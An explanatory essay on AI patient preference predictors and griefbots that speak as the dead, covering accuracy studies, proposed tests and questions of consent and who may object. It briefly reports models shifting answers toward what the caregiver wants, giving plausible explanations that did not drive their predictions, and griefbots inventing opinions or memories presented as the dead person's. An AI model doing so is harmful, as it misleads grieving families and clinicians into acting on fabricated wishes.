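Some critics would object to a predictor even if it were always right. In 2018 the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compared the PPP's evidence to what lawyers call naked statistical evidence. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 people at a concert got in without paying. Most of us would think it wrong to fine someone in the audience just for being there, even though he is 90% likely to be guilty, since none of the evidence is about him in particular. The critics argue that doctors who withhold CPR from the father because most men of 74 would decline it likewise fail to respect him as an individual.

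But the father also needs the decision to match what he wanted. If he wanted CPR and his daughter refused it, her careful reading of his letters would do little to make up for the mistake. Earp and colleagues add that a family can respect a grandfather's wish to refuse treatment in a coma without understanding why he has it. Reasons are still useful because they help people notice exceptions. A daughter who knows that her father dreaded CPR because it had broken a friend's ribs can ask whether his own risk is the same. If she were told only that he was 72% likely to decline, she would have no reasoning to check.

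Sharadin had a different objection to the P4. A language model's output can change with the politeness or vocabulary of the question, which has nothing to do with the patient. He also argued that producing text like the patient's is a different task from predicting his medical choices. Examiners can measure the first problem by asking the same question in 20 wordings. If the father "accepts" CPR in 11 and "declines" it in nine, the software's prediction is not stable. Earp and colleagues propose offering users only prompts that have passed such tests, and note that the framing of a question sways people too. Mishra and colleagues found that language models' answers also shift towards what the caregiver typing the question wants.

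Starke and Jox warned that a fine-tuned model might fall back on the views most common in its original training data, even for a patient who held the opposite view. Basu found that models differ in how aggressively they recommend treatment when nobody has told them what the patient wants, so two hospitals with different models could get different answers from the same sparse record. Earp and colleagues consider this a technical problem, because developers can choose how strongly fine-tuning changes a model. They adopt Meier's slogan, "let's build them and find out." Finding out would require the other-patient baseline, which directly shows how much the personal data contributes.

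They also hope that a P4 could explain its predictions. In their example, it cites an email of 6 June 1990 in which a man named John told Jack that he would never want to be kept alive in a state like that of Jack's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. John's family could look up the email and judge how much it matters. But a language model can give a convincing reason that did not affect its prediction. Examiners should therefore check that the email exists, then remove it from the training data, retrain the model and see whether the prediction changes.

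### Unhelpful or unnecessary?

Why would John's family need a prediction once they had his email? *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that a P4 should be accurate and should base its answer on the patient's own expressed beliefs and values. If his records contain relevant statements, people can read them, and the P4 is unnecessary. If the records contain none, the model answers from patterns in everyone else's text, and the P4 is unhelpful. It's also misleading, because it gives such answers with the same confidence as those based on the patient's own statements.

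She imagines Alice, who is unconscious with brain damage after a car crash and would be paralysed if she survived. In one version, Alice had written to a close friend a month earlier that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed. A P4 might correctly report that Alice would refuse life support, but fine-tuning would have removed the date, the friend and the long, serious conversation around the remark. In another version, Alice's records never mention the subject, and the P4 reports that she wants to stay on life support.

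Marchegiani thinks conflicting evidence is the most realistic case. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often said she agreed. She had recently told a friend about her doubts, but repeated the old view to her family because she feared their judgement. Because the old view appears far more often in her messages, a model trained on them would probably reproduce it. Developers could give more weight to recent or private messages, but Alice expressed both views recently and in private conversations.

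Her alternative is a patient preference retriever. It would search the patient's records for passages close in meaning to the question and display them word for word, with their dates and sources, sorted into those for and against treatment. The family and doctors would interpret them. If the retriever finds no relevant passages, it can return nothing, which a language model rarely does.

The retriever's sorting of evidence into "for" and "against" would also need checking, because it involves interpretation. In Marchegiani's sample output, Alice's registration as an organ donor appears as a sign that she may not have wanted life-sustaining treatment. But the registration concerns what happens to her organs after death, and plenty of donors would want doctors to do everything possible to save them first. Marchegiani acknowledges that a search may miss relevant passages. A search would also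 expose more private material than a P4, including other people's messages and perhaps an affair, so she suggests that someone bound by confidentiality could read the results first.

Marchegiani's dilemma is strongest when the record contains one clear statement or nothing at all. Some records fall between these extremes and contain hundreds of weak hints, such as how a man spoke about his brother's dialysis, which risks he took and how often he skipped appointments. No single hint would show a reader what he would choose, but a program might combine them into a better prediction than one based on his age and sex. Marchegiani would reply that this is still population statistics, and it is true that the program learned what such hints mean from other people. But the daughter also uses what she knows of people in general to interpret her father's remarks.

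Researchers could test whether the middle ground exists by removing every explicit statement about treatment from patients' records, fine-tuning the model on what remains, and comparing its predictions with a PPP's. If it did no better, Marchegiani would be right that a P4 adds nothing to a search. If it did clearly better, hospitals could show the P4's prediction next to the retriever's passages. Until someone runs this test, a retriever is the safer choice, because a family can check everything it displays.

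Some patients have neither a directive nor a relative to ask. Six of the 15 people in the Singapore study couldn't name anyone they would trust to decide for them. Kenny Choo, who worked on the study, says in Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* that for a growing number of people the choice is "AI versus nothing, or a stranger who has never met them". A predictor only as accurate as the average surrogate could still help such a patient. But people would also be least likely to object to its mistakes in these cases, because nobody at the bedside would know the patient well enough.

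### Best interests, and patients who never had a view

Predictions could also be useful where doctors don't aim for substituted judgement. In Singapore, according to Sim and colleagues, wishes recorded during advance care planning aren't legally binding, and doctors making resuscitation decisions are asked to consider the patient's best interests. In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (2026), Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues propose using AI preference predictions to improve best-interest decisions.

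What is good for a person depends partly on what they like and dread. If the father hated hospitals, three more months in one would be worth less to him than to someone who didn't mind them. If the prediction is used as evidence of what is good for him, a 65% chance that he would object is one consideration among several. This also partly answers a worry in Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* that an accurate P4 could oblige families and doctors to follow it even when they believed something else would be better for the patient.

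Doctors who use a language model's prediction risk counting the same evidence twice. A model given little information about the father will tend to predict that he would want whatever seems medically reasonable. If doctors add that prediction to their own view of what is medically reasonable, they will feel more certain without having learned anything. They should write down their own assessment before they see the prediction, then check what in his record supports the prediction.

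Some patients, including infants and some adults with profound intellectual disabilities, have never been able to weigh up a treatment. They have no earlier view to recover, so substituted judgement doesn't apply. A patient preference predictor (PPP) would attribute to them the opinions of people who were able to fill in a survey. A personalised patient preference predictor (P4) would have to learn from their carers' notes, and would imitate the carers. Testing predictions against held-out answers couldn't expose either error, because these patients have never given any answers.

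Software could still use a log of earlier procedures to estimate whether the patient will tolerate an oxygen mask or pull it off, and staff could check the estimate the same afternoon. Her distress is a good reason to look for a gentler treatment, but it doesn't show whether she would put up with the mask in exchange for another year of life, because she has never compared the two. Whoever makes that comparison for her, with or without an AI, is advocating for her and should say so.

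## Checking chatbots that speak as the dead

Most dead people leave plenty of past answers to test a chatbot's predictions against, unlike patients who have never been able to weigh up a treatment. The man whose daughter asked a chatbot whether to move his ashes left years of emails, enough to withhold some from the chatbot and test whether it can predict what he wrote in them. Without such a test, the family has only the daughter's impression of the chatbot, and she may be a less reliable judge than she thinks.

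### How developers build a griefbot

Griefbots differ in how much of their output the dead person said. In *Beloved Afterlives*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) audited the public documents of 93 memorial and related products and distinguished recorded answers, retrieved excerpts, scripted branches and open-ended generation. They point out that when a service generates fluent speech without showing a source, listeners have no obvious way to trace it to what the person supplied.

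The Californian company StoryFile films a person answering questions, and software later picks the clip that best fits what a relative asks. Ray Kurzweil's chatbot of his father works in a similar way, but retrieves text from letters and other writing. In both methods, the software only chooses which of the person's own words to give in answer to a question.

James Vlahos, a journalist, built his "Dadbot" to preserve the stories and personality of his terminally ill father. He recorded his father's memories and wrote a branching script that matched questions to stories. The stories were his father's, but Vlahos had to supply many of the greetings and linking remarks, which therefore reflect how he heard his father. His father was alive during the work and could have pointed out lines he would never use. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) reports that the project later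 grew into HereAfter AI, a service based on people's recorded stories.

Michael Bommer, who was dying of cancer, worked with the company Eternos on an avatar for his family. He recorded phrases so that software could copy his voice, and he talked about his life and opinions. The avatar composes new answers and speaks them in his voice. Bommer supplied far more relevant material than old messages would contain, but listeners can't tell by ear which sentences are based on his memories and which are invented, because the voice is the same.

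Joshua Barbeau had much less material when he made a bot of his fiancée eight years after her death. He gave Project December, a website that ran on the language model GPT-3, a short description of her and some of her old messages. GPT-3 could take her writing style and a few facts about her from these, but it had to make up everything else. Spitale and Germani report that the conversation gave Barbeau comfort and a sense of farewell. It could do this even if it contained nothing she had ever thought.

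Developers with a large archive of a person's messages can fine-tune a model on it. The model learns far more of the person's habits from thousands of messages than it could from a short prompt, but nobody can then trace a sentence it writes to a particular message.

The daughter's question about the ashes could get a different reply from each method.

| Method | Possible reply | Where it comes from |
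|---|---|---|
| Recorded answers | A clip about the churchyard where his parents lie | His words, about another grave |
| Retrieved passages | "I could stay here for ever" | His words, about a rented cottage |
| Scripted branches | "You know I hate a fuss", then a story about a funeral | His story, after a line his daughter wrote |
| Prompt with a few messages | "I want to stay here, love" | "Love" from a message, the wish from the language model |
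| Model trained on an archive | "I want to stay here, near the allotment" | The allotment from his emails, the wish perhaps from nowhere |

### Sounding like him

A relative who says a bot "sounds just like him" is judging its style, but a bot can get the style right and the opinions wrong. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) compared AI-written replies with real ones from a volunteer whose private messages covered a decade. Five strangers chose replies from some of the AI systems at least as often as the real ones, while seven acquaintances chose the real ones most often. The panels were tiny and there was only one volunteer, but the result suggests that a reply can seem human without sounding like the person it imitates.

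*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the same experiment, fine-tuning captured everyday chat better, while methods that looked things up in the messages did better on personal opinions and preferences. The griefbot that sounds most like the father may therefore be the wrong one to ask about his views.

People can mistake an imitation for someone they know well. *IMPersona* (2025) had judges chat with imitations of people they knew. The best system, which combined fine-tuning with a searchable memory, passed as human 44.44% of the time, compared with 25% for one that relied on a prompt.

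Wellyanto and colleagues made the comparison harder by including the real person. They built a bot of one team member from ten years of messages, and 20 of that person's friends and colleagues took part. In 20 rounds, participants chatted with both the bot and the real person, and they picked the real person 13 times. In another ten rounds, judges compared the bot with a friend pretending to be the team member, and they picked the bot seven times. Guessing would produce results at least this lopsided 26% of the time in the first test and 34% in the second, so neither is strong evidence that the judges did more than guess.

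Even a clear win would mainly have shown that the chatbot could imitate a person's style, because the rules barred personal questions. The players discussed problems such as how to get a baby elephant down from the roof of a skyscraper. A friend can recognise someone's jokes and punctuation in such a conversation, but it reveals little about what that person thinks of their brother, their church or their own funeral.

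An experiment with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who was then alive, came closer to testing opinions. Researchers trained GPT-3 on his writings and asked both Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions. They then showed people his answer to each question mixed in with four from the model. According to *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023), 25 experts on his work picked the real answer 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. People with no background in philosophy did little better than guessing.

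Relatives know a person well on some subjects but not on others. The daughter knows how her father teased her and how he signed off, but she may never have heard him talk about burial. If the bot is right about everything she can check, she will be inclined to trust what it says about the ashes, which she can't check.

### What the mourner supplies

In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) had sixteen bereaved people try two versions of a griefbot. One version spoke as the dead person ("I love tulips"), and the other spoke about them ("Jenny's favorite flower was the tulip"). Each participant spent about 20 minutes with each version, in random order. A researcher pasted the participants' messages into ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and lightly edited the replies, which took 60 to 90 seconds to arrive.

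The bots worked only from what the participants had said about the dead person in a short survey and at the start of the session, with no letters or recordings. Any specific fact a bot got right about that person had therefore come from the participant, unless it was a lucky guess.

Participants nevertheless found the first-person version vivid, and some found it comforting. They cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was accurate. One man's bot got his stepfather's background right, but one greeting his stepfather would never have used spoiled the conversation for good. A woman accepted "mija" from the bot speaking as her grandmother, but not the other Spanish endearments.

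Invented lines could also feel right. One bot asked, "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?", and the participant wondered where that had come from. It most likely came from GPT-4's training, because a language model would write this sort of thing for any affectionate older relative, and many grieving people would feel that it was meant for them. Another participant thought the third-person version was more like her grandmother, who used to talk at her without listening. The researchers hadn't known this, so the long descriptive replies matched her grandmother by accident.

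Changing "I" to "he" makes a griefbot more honest, but it doesn't make people more sceptical. The third-person wording was supposed to remind participants that they were not talking to the dead, and it often failed. Participants addressed that version as "grandma" or "grandpa" right after it introduced itself as someone speaking about them. When one man asked his grandfather for advice, the bot described what his grandfather would have said, and the man replied, "That sounds like him."

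These were single sessions with a slow prototype, and the researchers weren't measuring accuracy. It is also reasonable to want comfort more than facts. But if people approve of a reply because it feels right, their approval isn't evidence that the dead person would have said it.

Longer use gives the mourner even more influence. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to a griefbot for at least a month. Most used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot. Participants chose what to tell the bot, and one woman left out anything about her grandmother that might bring shame on the family. They also corrected it, as when another woman told her bot, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way."

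A correction like this may well make the bot more like the real father. It also brings the bot closer to what the daughter wants to hear, and the conversation gives no way to tell the two effects apart. Some users explained errors away instead of correcting them. One man blamed his bot's forgetfulness on his late uncle's age, and so took a technical fault as another way the bot resembled his uncle.

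Users' memories changed as well. One woman said she would gradually forget her father's stern side because she didn't want him to become like that. Another showed her grandmother's bot an old photograph. It replied that the day had been windy and that when the granddaughter was told to wear her scarf, she had wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. The woman could not remember this and began to wonder whether it had happened.

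After a few months of using a griefbot, a user may find it more convincing because her memories have shifted towards what it says. Anyone who wants to test a griefbot should therefore ask relatives to write down their memories of the dead person before they use it. Families should also keep original letters and photographs apart from anything the bot has produced, so that no one later mistakes a detail it invented for part of the record.

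### How well models predict the living

Language models can imitate living people in the same way, and researchers can test those imitations against what the people themselves say they think. The best-known test is the study of 1,052 Americans that encouraged supporters of patient preference predictors. The team has since repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 and published plain accuracy figures.

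Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview each participant for about two hours, on topics ranging from childhood to encounters with the police. Participants also filled in surveys. The researchers then asked the model to answer 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as each person would. They removed those questions from the survey material the model was given, and dropped from the test any question that overlapped substantially with the interview.

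| Method | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always the sample's commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic details | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Smaller model also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

With the interview, the model closed half the gap between the accuracy of always giving the most common answer and the consistency of people's own answers. The surveys brought that to about two-thirds. The model was therefore using real information about individuals, which shows that a good record can support good predictions. The team's original score of 85%, relative to people's own consistency, overstated how well the models did, because always giving the most common answer would score 75% on that scale.

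The team also had a language model reduce the interviews to bullet points, which removed each person's way of talking. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%, so the predictions depended almost entirely on what people had said about their lives. A person's way of talking makes a griefbot convincing, but it hardly helps the model predict that person's opinions.

The interview and surveys did not help the model predict what people did with real money. In five economic games, which involved choices such as how much to share with a stranger, the model's average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it had the interview and surveys. The error was 0.27 with demographic details alone, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice every time. A chatbot given a full account of a father's views on generosity may still fail to predict whether he would have lent his son the deposit for a house.

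A larger set of tests was much less encouraging. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes data from 2,058 Americans who spent an average of 2.42 hours answering 500 questions. Peng, Gui and colleagues (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025) used these answers to build "digital twins" of the participants, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They scored each twin by how close its answer was to the person's, from 0 for the opposite end of the scale to 1 for a perfect match.

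Twins given all the personal data had an average accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins given only demographic details and 0.734 for a model given no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629, so "75% accurate" is less impressive than it sounds. The twins' answers were also closer to those of the model with no personal data than to those of the people they represented.

The personal data did help to rank people. The correlation between twins' and people's answers was 0.20, against 0.15 with demographics only (1 would be perfect). Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen without any gain in accuracy. Suppose two similar people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics alone might both answer 3, while twins built from the full data answer 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but only the second pair ranks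 the two people correctly.

The two projects used different models and questions. Peng's team mostly used GPT-4.1, although newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. Many of the team's questions came from new experiments, while Park's questions were about religion, politics, family and other subjects that a life interview tends to cover. Park's interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four more in ten. A griefbot should likewise do best on subjects close to those in the archive, which is usually where a family needs it least.

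Everyday writing may be a weaker source than an interview. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 and three small models on the Facebook posts of 125 people, about 870 words each on average. The models answered a personality questionnaire as each person. Having the posts didn't consistently make their answers more accurate. On openness to new experience, one small model was off by 0.49 points on a five-point scale with the posts and by 0.47 without them. GPT-4's error fell from 0.58 to 0.50 with the posts, but for the least open quarter of people it was about 1.1.

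Stronger models and longer archives might give better results, since 870 words is very little. The failure on unusual people is more worrying for griefbots, because a model that drifts towards the average will most misrepresent the eccentric relatives whom people miss for being different.

### A test with letters the bot has never seen

A daughter built a bot from the 400 letters and emails her father left, and she wants to know how far to trust it. Examiners could test it as follows.

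1. Withhold 40 letters in which he gives an opinion, along with any replies or other letters that reveal it. Build a test version of the bot from what remains.
2. Have someone write a question about the subject of each withheld letter without hinting at the answer, for example "What did you make of Peter's plan to sell the shop?"
3. Put the questions to the griefbot and to a generic bot. The generic bot uses the same language model and plays a retired electrician of the same age, town, religion and politics. It also gets a list of the father's favourite phrases, but none of his letters.
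4. Read both answers, in random order, to relatives who have not seen the withheld letters or used the bot. Ask which sounds more like him.
5. Have an editor who doesn't know which bot wrote which answer reduce both to plain statements, such as "He thought Peter should wait a year." Show these to other relatives with the real letter, and ask which is closer to it.

Suppose the griefbot wins 33 of the 40 comparisons in step 4 and 23 in step 5. If the two bots imitated the father's voice equally well, the griefbot would almost never win as many as 33. But if it were no closer to his opinions than the generic bot, it would still win 23 or more about 21% of the time. It would need 26 wins to bring that probability below 5%. The daughter therefore has strong evidence that the griefbot imitates her father's voice better than the generic bot does, but no good evidence that it expresses his opinions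 better.

She shouldn't conclude that the griefbot's answers reflect nothing of the dead person's views. Even if its answers were closer to the letters 60% of the time, it would reach 26 wins in only about a third of such tests. With 100 withheld letters and a pass mark of 59, it would pass about 60% of the time. A family with only a few dozen letters can't settle the question this way.

The examiners can learn more by marking every sentence in the griefbot's answers as recorded, inferred or invented. A sentence is recorded if the father said the same thing in the material the bot received, inferred if the marker can point to passages that support it, and invented if there are none. Two people should mark separately, because they will sometimes disagree about what supports an inference. Suppose the 40 answers contain 200 sentences, and the withheld letters confirm or contradict half of them.

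| Mark | Sentences | Checkable | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 50 | 30 | 27 (90%) |
| Inferred | 60 | 40 | 26 (65%) |
| Invented | 90 | 30 | 12 (40%) |
| All | 200 | 100 | 65 (65%) |

Even a recorded opinion can be wrong, because he may have changed his mind or told someone else something different. The overall score of 65% combines three kinds of sentence that differ widely in accuracy, and the griefbot invented almost half of what it wrote. If the generic bot's statements on the same subjects were right 60% of the time, the griefbot's inferences would be only slightly more accurate than a stranger's guesses, and its inventions would be less accurate.

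The marks would be as useful to the daughter as the scores. In "I want to stay here, near the allotment", the allotment comes from an email, but the griefbot invented the wish to stay. A griefbot could show the marks beside each sentence, with links to sources such as that email, although someone would have to check that the links were genuine.

Letters are also an imperfect record of what someone thought, since people write to please their readers. The father may have told his sister he liked his retirement flat and his brother he hated it. The withheld letters should therefore include some written to people whose correspondence with him the bot was never given. If the bot predicts what he told his daughter but not what he told his brother, it has learned how he behaved as a father, which reflects only part of what he thought.

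### Questions he never considered

Suppose an election is held five years after his death, and the family asks the bot how he would have voted. He had no opinion of the candidates, so the bot can't report one. It could truthfully say that he voted for the same party in nine elections in a row. It could also guess how he would have voted if he had woken up on polling day just as he was in his last year, or if he had lived through those five years. The two guesses could differ, because five years of illness, news and arguments with his grandchildren might have changed him.

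Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, a conceptual paper, suggests judging an imitation by the range of things a person might have said. People don't answer consistently even when they are alive, as the two-week retests show. Brunet compares this with the difference between weather and climate. Nobody can say whether it will rain on a given day next year, but a forecaster can know how often it rains at that time of year. The target is then a set of probabilities,

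P(response | history, context),

and not a single correct reply. "There is about a 70% chance that he would have voted for them again" could be a well-supported claim about the father. "I'd have voted for them" presents the same evidence as a decision that he made.

Brunet calls it a category error to compare an imitation with what the original person did six months later, because that person might not do the same thing twice. This is a fair objection to judging an imitation by one answer. Over many questions, though, the person's real answers are the best evidence of how likely they were to give each answer, and Brunet also proposes scoring an imitation's forecasts against real answers.

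Examiners can test the bot on old letters by pretending that the father died earlier. They give it only what he wrote up to 1995, then ask for his views on events of the next five years that he later discussed. The bot has to state how likely each answer is to be right. If it gives 30 answers a 70% chance, about 21 should be right. If only 14 are, the family should have less confidence in its answers about an election after his real death. The test can't cover changes in his views that he didn't live to make, but it shows how quickly the bot's predictions get worse for events further beyond the letters it was given.

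Some answers will be almost certain. If the father spent 40 years as a union organiser and a candidate promised to ban unions, he would have voted against that candidate in almost any version of his later life, so it seems reasonable to say he would have. If the plausible versions split 55 to 45 on how he would vote, neither answer is true of him, and the honest reply is that he could have voted either way.

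Where his ashes should go may be a question of this second kind, and his answer might also have depended on who asked. If his daughter had asked while he was alive, his most likely reply may have been "Wherever suits you, love." In that case, a bot that always states a preference would be wrong about him whichever place it chose.

Probabilities don't help when a sentence performs an act, such as forgiving someone or giving permission. One woman Li and Lan interviewed felt guilty for having thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. She said talking to the bot felt like being forgiven, though she knew it wasn't real. In an Arizona court in 2025, an avatar of a murdered man addressed forgiving words to his killer. But "I forgive you" is only forgiveness if the injured person says it, and the grandmother never did. The granddaughter could still take comfort in any excellent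 evidence that her grandmother would have forgiven her. Similarly, a bot can offer evidence that the father would have agreed to the move, but it can't give his permission.

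## Deciding who may make the AI speak and who may object

Suppose tests showed that the father's griefbot predicted his opinions far better than a generic bot could. The son might still object that his father hated talking machines and would never have agreed to become one. Better predictions wouldn't answer that objection, because the son is asking who gave his sister permission.

Permission doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Michael Bommer authorised the avatar that speaks in his voice, but it generates new answers, any of which could misrepresent him. Some replicas have neither permission nor accuracy. In 2020 Kanye West gave his then-wife, Kim Kardashian, a hologram of her dead father for her birthday. According to Index on Censorship's *Do the dead have free expression?* (2025), the hologram told her she had married "the most, most, most, most, most genius man in the whole world". Her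 father had no chance to approve the hologram or what it said.

### The problem of speaking for others

In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, the philosopher Linda Alcoff (1991) asked whether it is ever legitimate to speak for other people, particularly those with less privilege than the speaker. She started from two claims. The first is that a speaker's social position affects what their words mean and whether they are true. If a care home manager says that a resident is happy there, listeners have reason to remember that he needs to fill the room, and his position also affects what he notices about her. The second is that speaking from some privileged positions is dangerous because it can reinforce the oppression of the people the speaker means to help.

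An AI makes the first problem worse, because when the manager prompts it from the woman's device, his position appears to be hers.

Some feminists concluded that they should stop speaking for others altogether. Alcoff discusses the philosopher Joyce Trebilcot, who renounced the practice within her own community because she thought getting other women to replace their beliefs with hers was a kind of coercion. On this view, people with influence should stay respectfully silent and work for conditions in which others can speak for themselves.

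The main objection to retreat is that silence can also do harm, and Alcoff did not recommend a general retreat. In the care home, retreat is partly right. Staff should stop guessing what the woman thinks and find her a device she can control, but if the meeting about her placement is tomorrow, somebody who knows her should probably say something. No change in conditions will let a whale attend a hearing about shipping lanes. If everyone who cares about whales stays silent out of respect, the hearing will still go ahead, with evidence from the shipping companies.

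The philosopher Wendy Salkin, in *Speaking for Others*, lists good reasons to accept an outsider as a spokesperson. The people concerned may be excluded from the discussion, or speaking may burden them unfairly or expose them to harm. Listeners may refuse to believe them, or they may have asked the outsider to speak for them. Kadeem, the speech-device user whose bank kept hanging up because staff took him for an AI, could reasonably ask a friend to ring. The friend would then have his authority, but an app that rang the bank without being asked would not.

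### How listeners create a spokesperson

Salkin argues that unelected people who speak for a group get that role from their audience. Listeners may attribute the speaker's words to the group, treat the speaker as a credible source on what the group wants, rely on what the speaker tells them, or invite the speaker to stand in for the group. The speaker can acquire the role without the group's permission and without wanting it.

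She is writing about political representatives, but an AI can acquire the role in the same way. Suppose a hospital's preference predictor estimates a 72% chance that an unconscious man would decline CPR, and a doctor writes "patient declines CPR" in the notes. The software's developers may have said that it only makes estimates, but the doctor has recorded the estimate as the patient's refusal, and the next doctor to read the notes will probably act on it.

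On Salkin's account, an authorised representative has more discretion over what to say, and only an authorised one can make concessions on the group's behalf. Someone without authority may still have useful information about what the group wants. The limit on concessions also applies to the father's griefbot, which couldn't give up his family's claim to a plot in the churchyard.

She thinks listeners have duties too. Before treating someone as a group's representative, they should have reason to believe that the person knows enough and is willing to represent the group, and that the group has authorised them or would. They should also check for any special reason against it. The tests in the earlier sections address only whether the AI knows enough, so a doctor or judge who is satisfied that it does still has to check the other conditions.

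Listeners who pick the wrong spokesperson may stop looking for the right one. *Representation and Epistemic Violence* (Townsend and Lupin, 2021) describes an Aboriginal civil servant in Australia, called Jay in the research it cites, whose colleagues treated his opinions as the Indigenous view. He told them to ask Aboriginal people themselves, but they carried on as before. Townsend and Lupin argue that this silences the group as well as the individual, because officials believe they have already consulted the group. Jay tried to refuse the role, but a chatbot will refuse it only if its developer has designed it to.

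### What 93 products disclose

A relative who wants to object to a griefbot usually has to start with the company's website, so Shi and DiFranzo examined what the public could learn about 93 products without opening an account. They called information "thin" if it was missing, ambiguous or too general for a reader to work out what would happen. The table counts the products with thin information on each subject.

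| Type of product | Who consented or had authority | How to object | How to delete or export | Where the words come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human memorials (53) | 51 | 49 | 45 | 19 |
| Pet memorials (17) | 17 | 15 | 12 | 6 |
| Persona and voice tools (23) | 14 | 18 | 20 | 19 |
| All products (93) | 82 | 82 | 77 | 44 |

Companies made it easy to create a representation and showed customers how to upload photographs, choose a voice or start an interview. For 53 products, the company took the customer's word that they were entitled to do this, and for another 12 it was unclear whether anyone checked. People who wanted to complain had much less guidance. Fifty-two products offered a general report form, 12 gave only an email address and 18 had no visible way to complain. The other 11 described a clearer process for impersonation or takedown requests.

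Shi and DiFranzo classed only four of 93 products as source grounded, but the other 89 do not necessarily make things up. Of those, 45 were limited to scripts or recordings, which people can usually trace. The remaining 44 had general guardrails, unclear limits or no visible policy on where the words come from.

None of the 17 pet products came with an explanation of what happens when caregivers disagree. Suppose a couple separate and their dog later dies. One of them uploads photographs and has an app write messages in the dog's voice. The other likes the photographs but finds the messages grotesque. The company will presumably side with whoever holds the account. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that companies keep shared photographs, written tributes and generated speech separate, so that the couple could remove the messages without losing the photographs.

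One person did most of the audit's coding, and nobody measured whether a second coder would have agreed. The researchers searched mainly in English and read only public pages, so a company with an excellent complaints process behind its login would have scored badly. They did not submit any complaints or deletion requests. The headline figure of 82 for consent also depends on the counting rule. Checks on the represented person were weak or unclear in 65 products, and the total reached 82 only when the researchers included whether the company explained how it handles family disputes. All 24 static memorial sites counted as thin under this rule, although a page of photographs and dates doesn't attribute new statements to anyone.

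The pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers. When Shi and DiFranzo dropped the 20 products they were least sure about, information on consent was still thin in 64 of the other 73, or 88%, the same share as before. They also have a good answer to the objection about hidden safeguards, which is that a brother without an account can't use a complaints process that only customers can see.

### When a video reaches strangers

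In March 2024, AI-generated videos of dead Chinese celebrities spread on short-video platforms. One showed the singer and actor Qiao Renliang greeting his fans. As Shi and DiFranzo recount from Chinese press reports, his father said that nobody had consulted the family and that he wanted the video removed. Later reports said it had been taken down, but Shi and DiFranzo could not confirm that every platform had removed it or that new uploads had been blocked. Legal Daily, a Chinese newspaper, linked such videos to a wider trade that included paid courses in making them.

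If a fan had made the video and watched it alone, the father would probably never have known. Once the video was published, the family wanted to know who had approved it and how to get it taken down. Viewers needed to know it was synthetic, and the platforms had to decide whose request to act on and what to do about copies.

A label reading "AI-generated" would have helped the viewers but not the father, who already knew his son had not recorded the greeting. Even if the father had approved it, that would not have shown that his son would have said those words. Shi and DiFranzo conclude that a public replica needs separate records of who authorised it, what its words are based on, and how people can object.

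Even within a family, a person's authority to make an AI speak for a dead relative depends on what they do with its answers. A daughter may need nobody's permission to type questions to her father's griefbot in private. If she plays its answer at a family meeting to influence the decision about his ashes, her brother shares in that decision and is entitled to know how she produced the answer and to challenge its content. Her closeness to her father could not justify posting the clip online to shame her brother.

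This problem is most extreme in political uses. The parents of Joaquin Oliver, who died in a school shooting in Florida in 2018, made an AI version of him that asked members of Congress for gun reform. In India in 2024, a fake video showed the daughter of the Tamil Tigers' founder urging Tamils to fight for freedom, more than a decade after her death. Index on Censorship points out that neither could have consented to a technology that did not exist when they died. Joaquin's parents have a far stronger claim to speak about him than an anonymous video maker has to speak for a dead woman. They could also make the whole case for gun reform in their own names, and making it in his adds emotional force but doesn't provide evidence of what he thought.

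### Donors, recipients and people who have to listen

A griefbot involves several people, though discussions of consent often mention only "the user". Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, whose work Shi and DiFranzo build on, distinguish three roles. The data donor is the person whose messages and recordings go into the bot. The data recipient holds that material after the donor's death, and the service interactant is whoever is meant to talk to the bot. The daughter is both recipient and interactant. If she gave the bot to her children, they would also be interactants, though they had not chosen any of this.

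Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska illustrate the conflicts with invented services. In one story, a woman, Bianca, uploads her grandmother's messages to a free app. While she is cooking carbonara from her grandmother's recipe, the bot advises her, in her grandmother's voice, to order it from a delivery company instead. Bianca wants to say goodbye to the bot properly, but the app lets her delete only her own account. Even if her grandmother had agreed to a talking portrait, she probably would not have agreed to advertise takeaways.

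In another story, a dying man named Henry secretly builds a bot of himself and prepays for 20 years. His son ignores the invitation and gets many reminders, some written by the bot. His daughter tries it, finds it exhausting and asks the company to switch it off. The company refuses because its contract was with Henry. Henry consented fully, but his children need protection. In a milder real case, Michael Bommer's wife was unsure whether she would use his avatar after he died.

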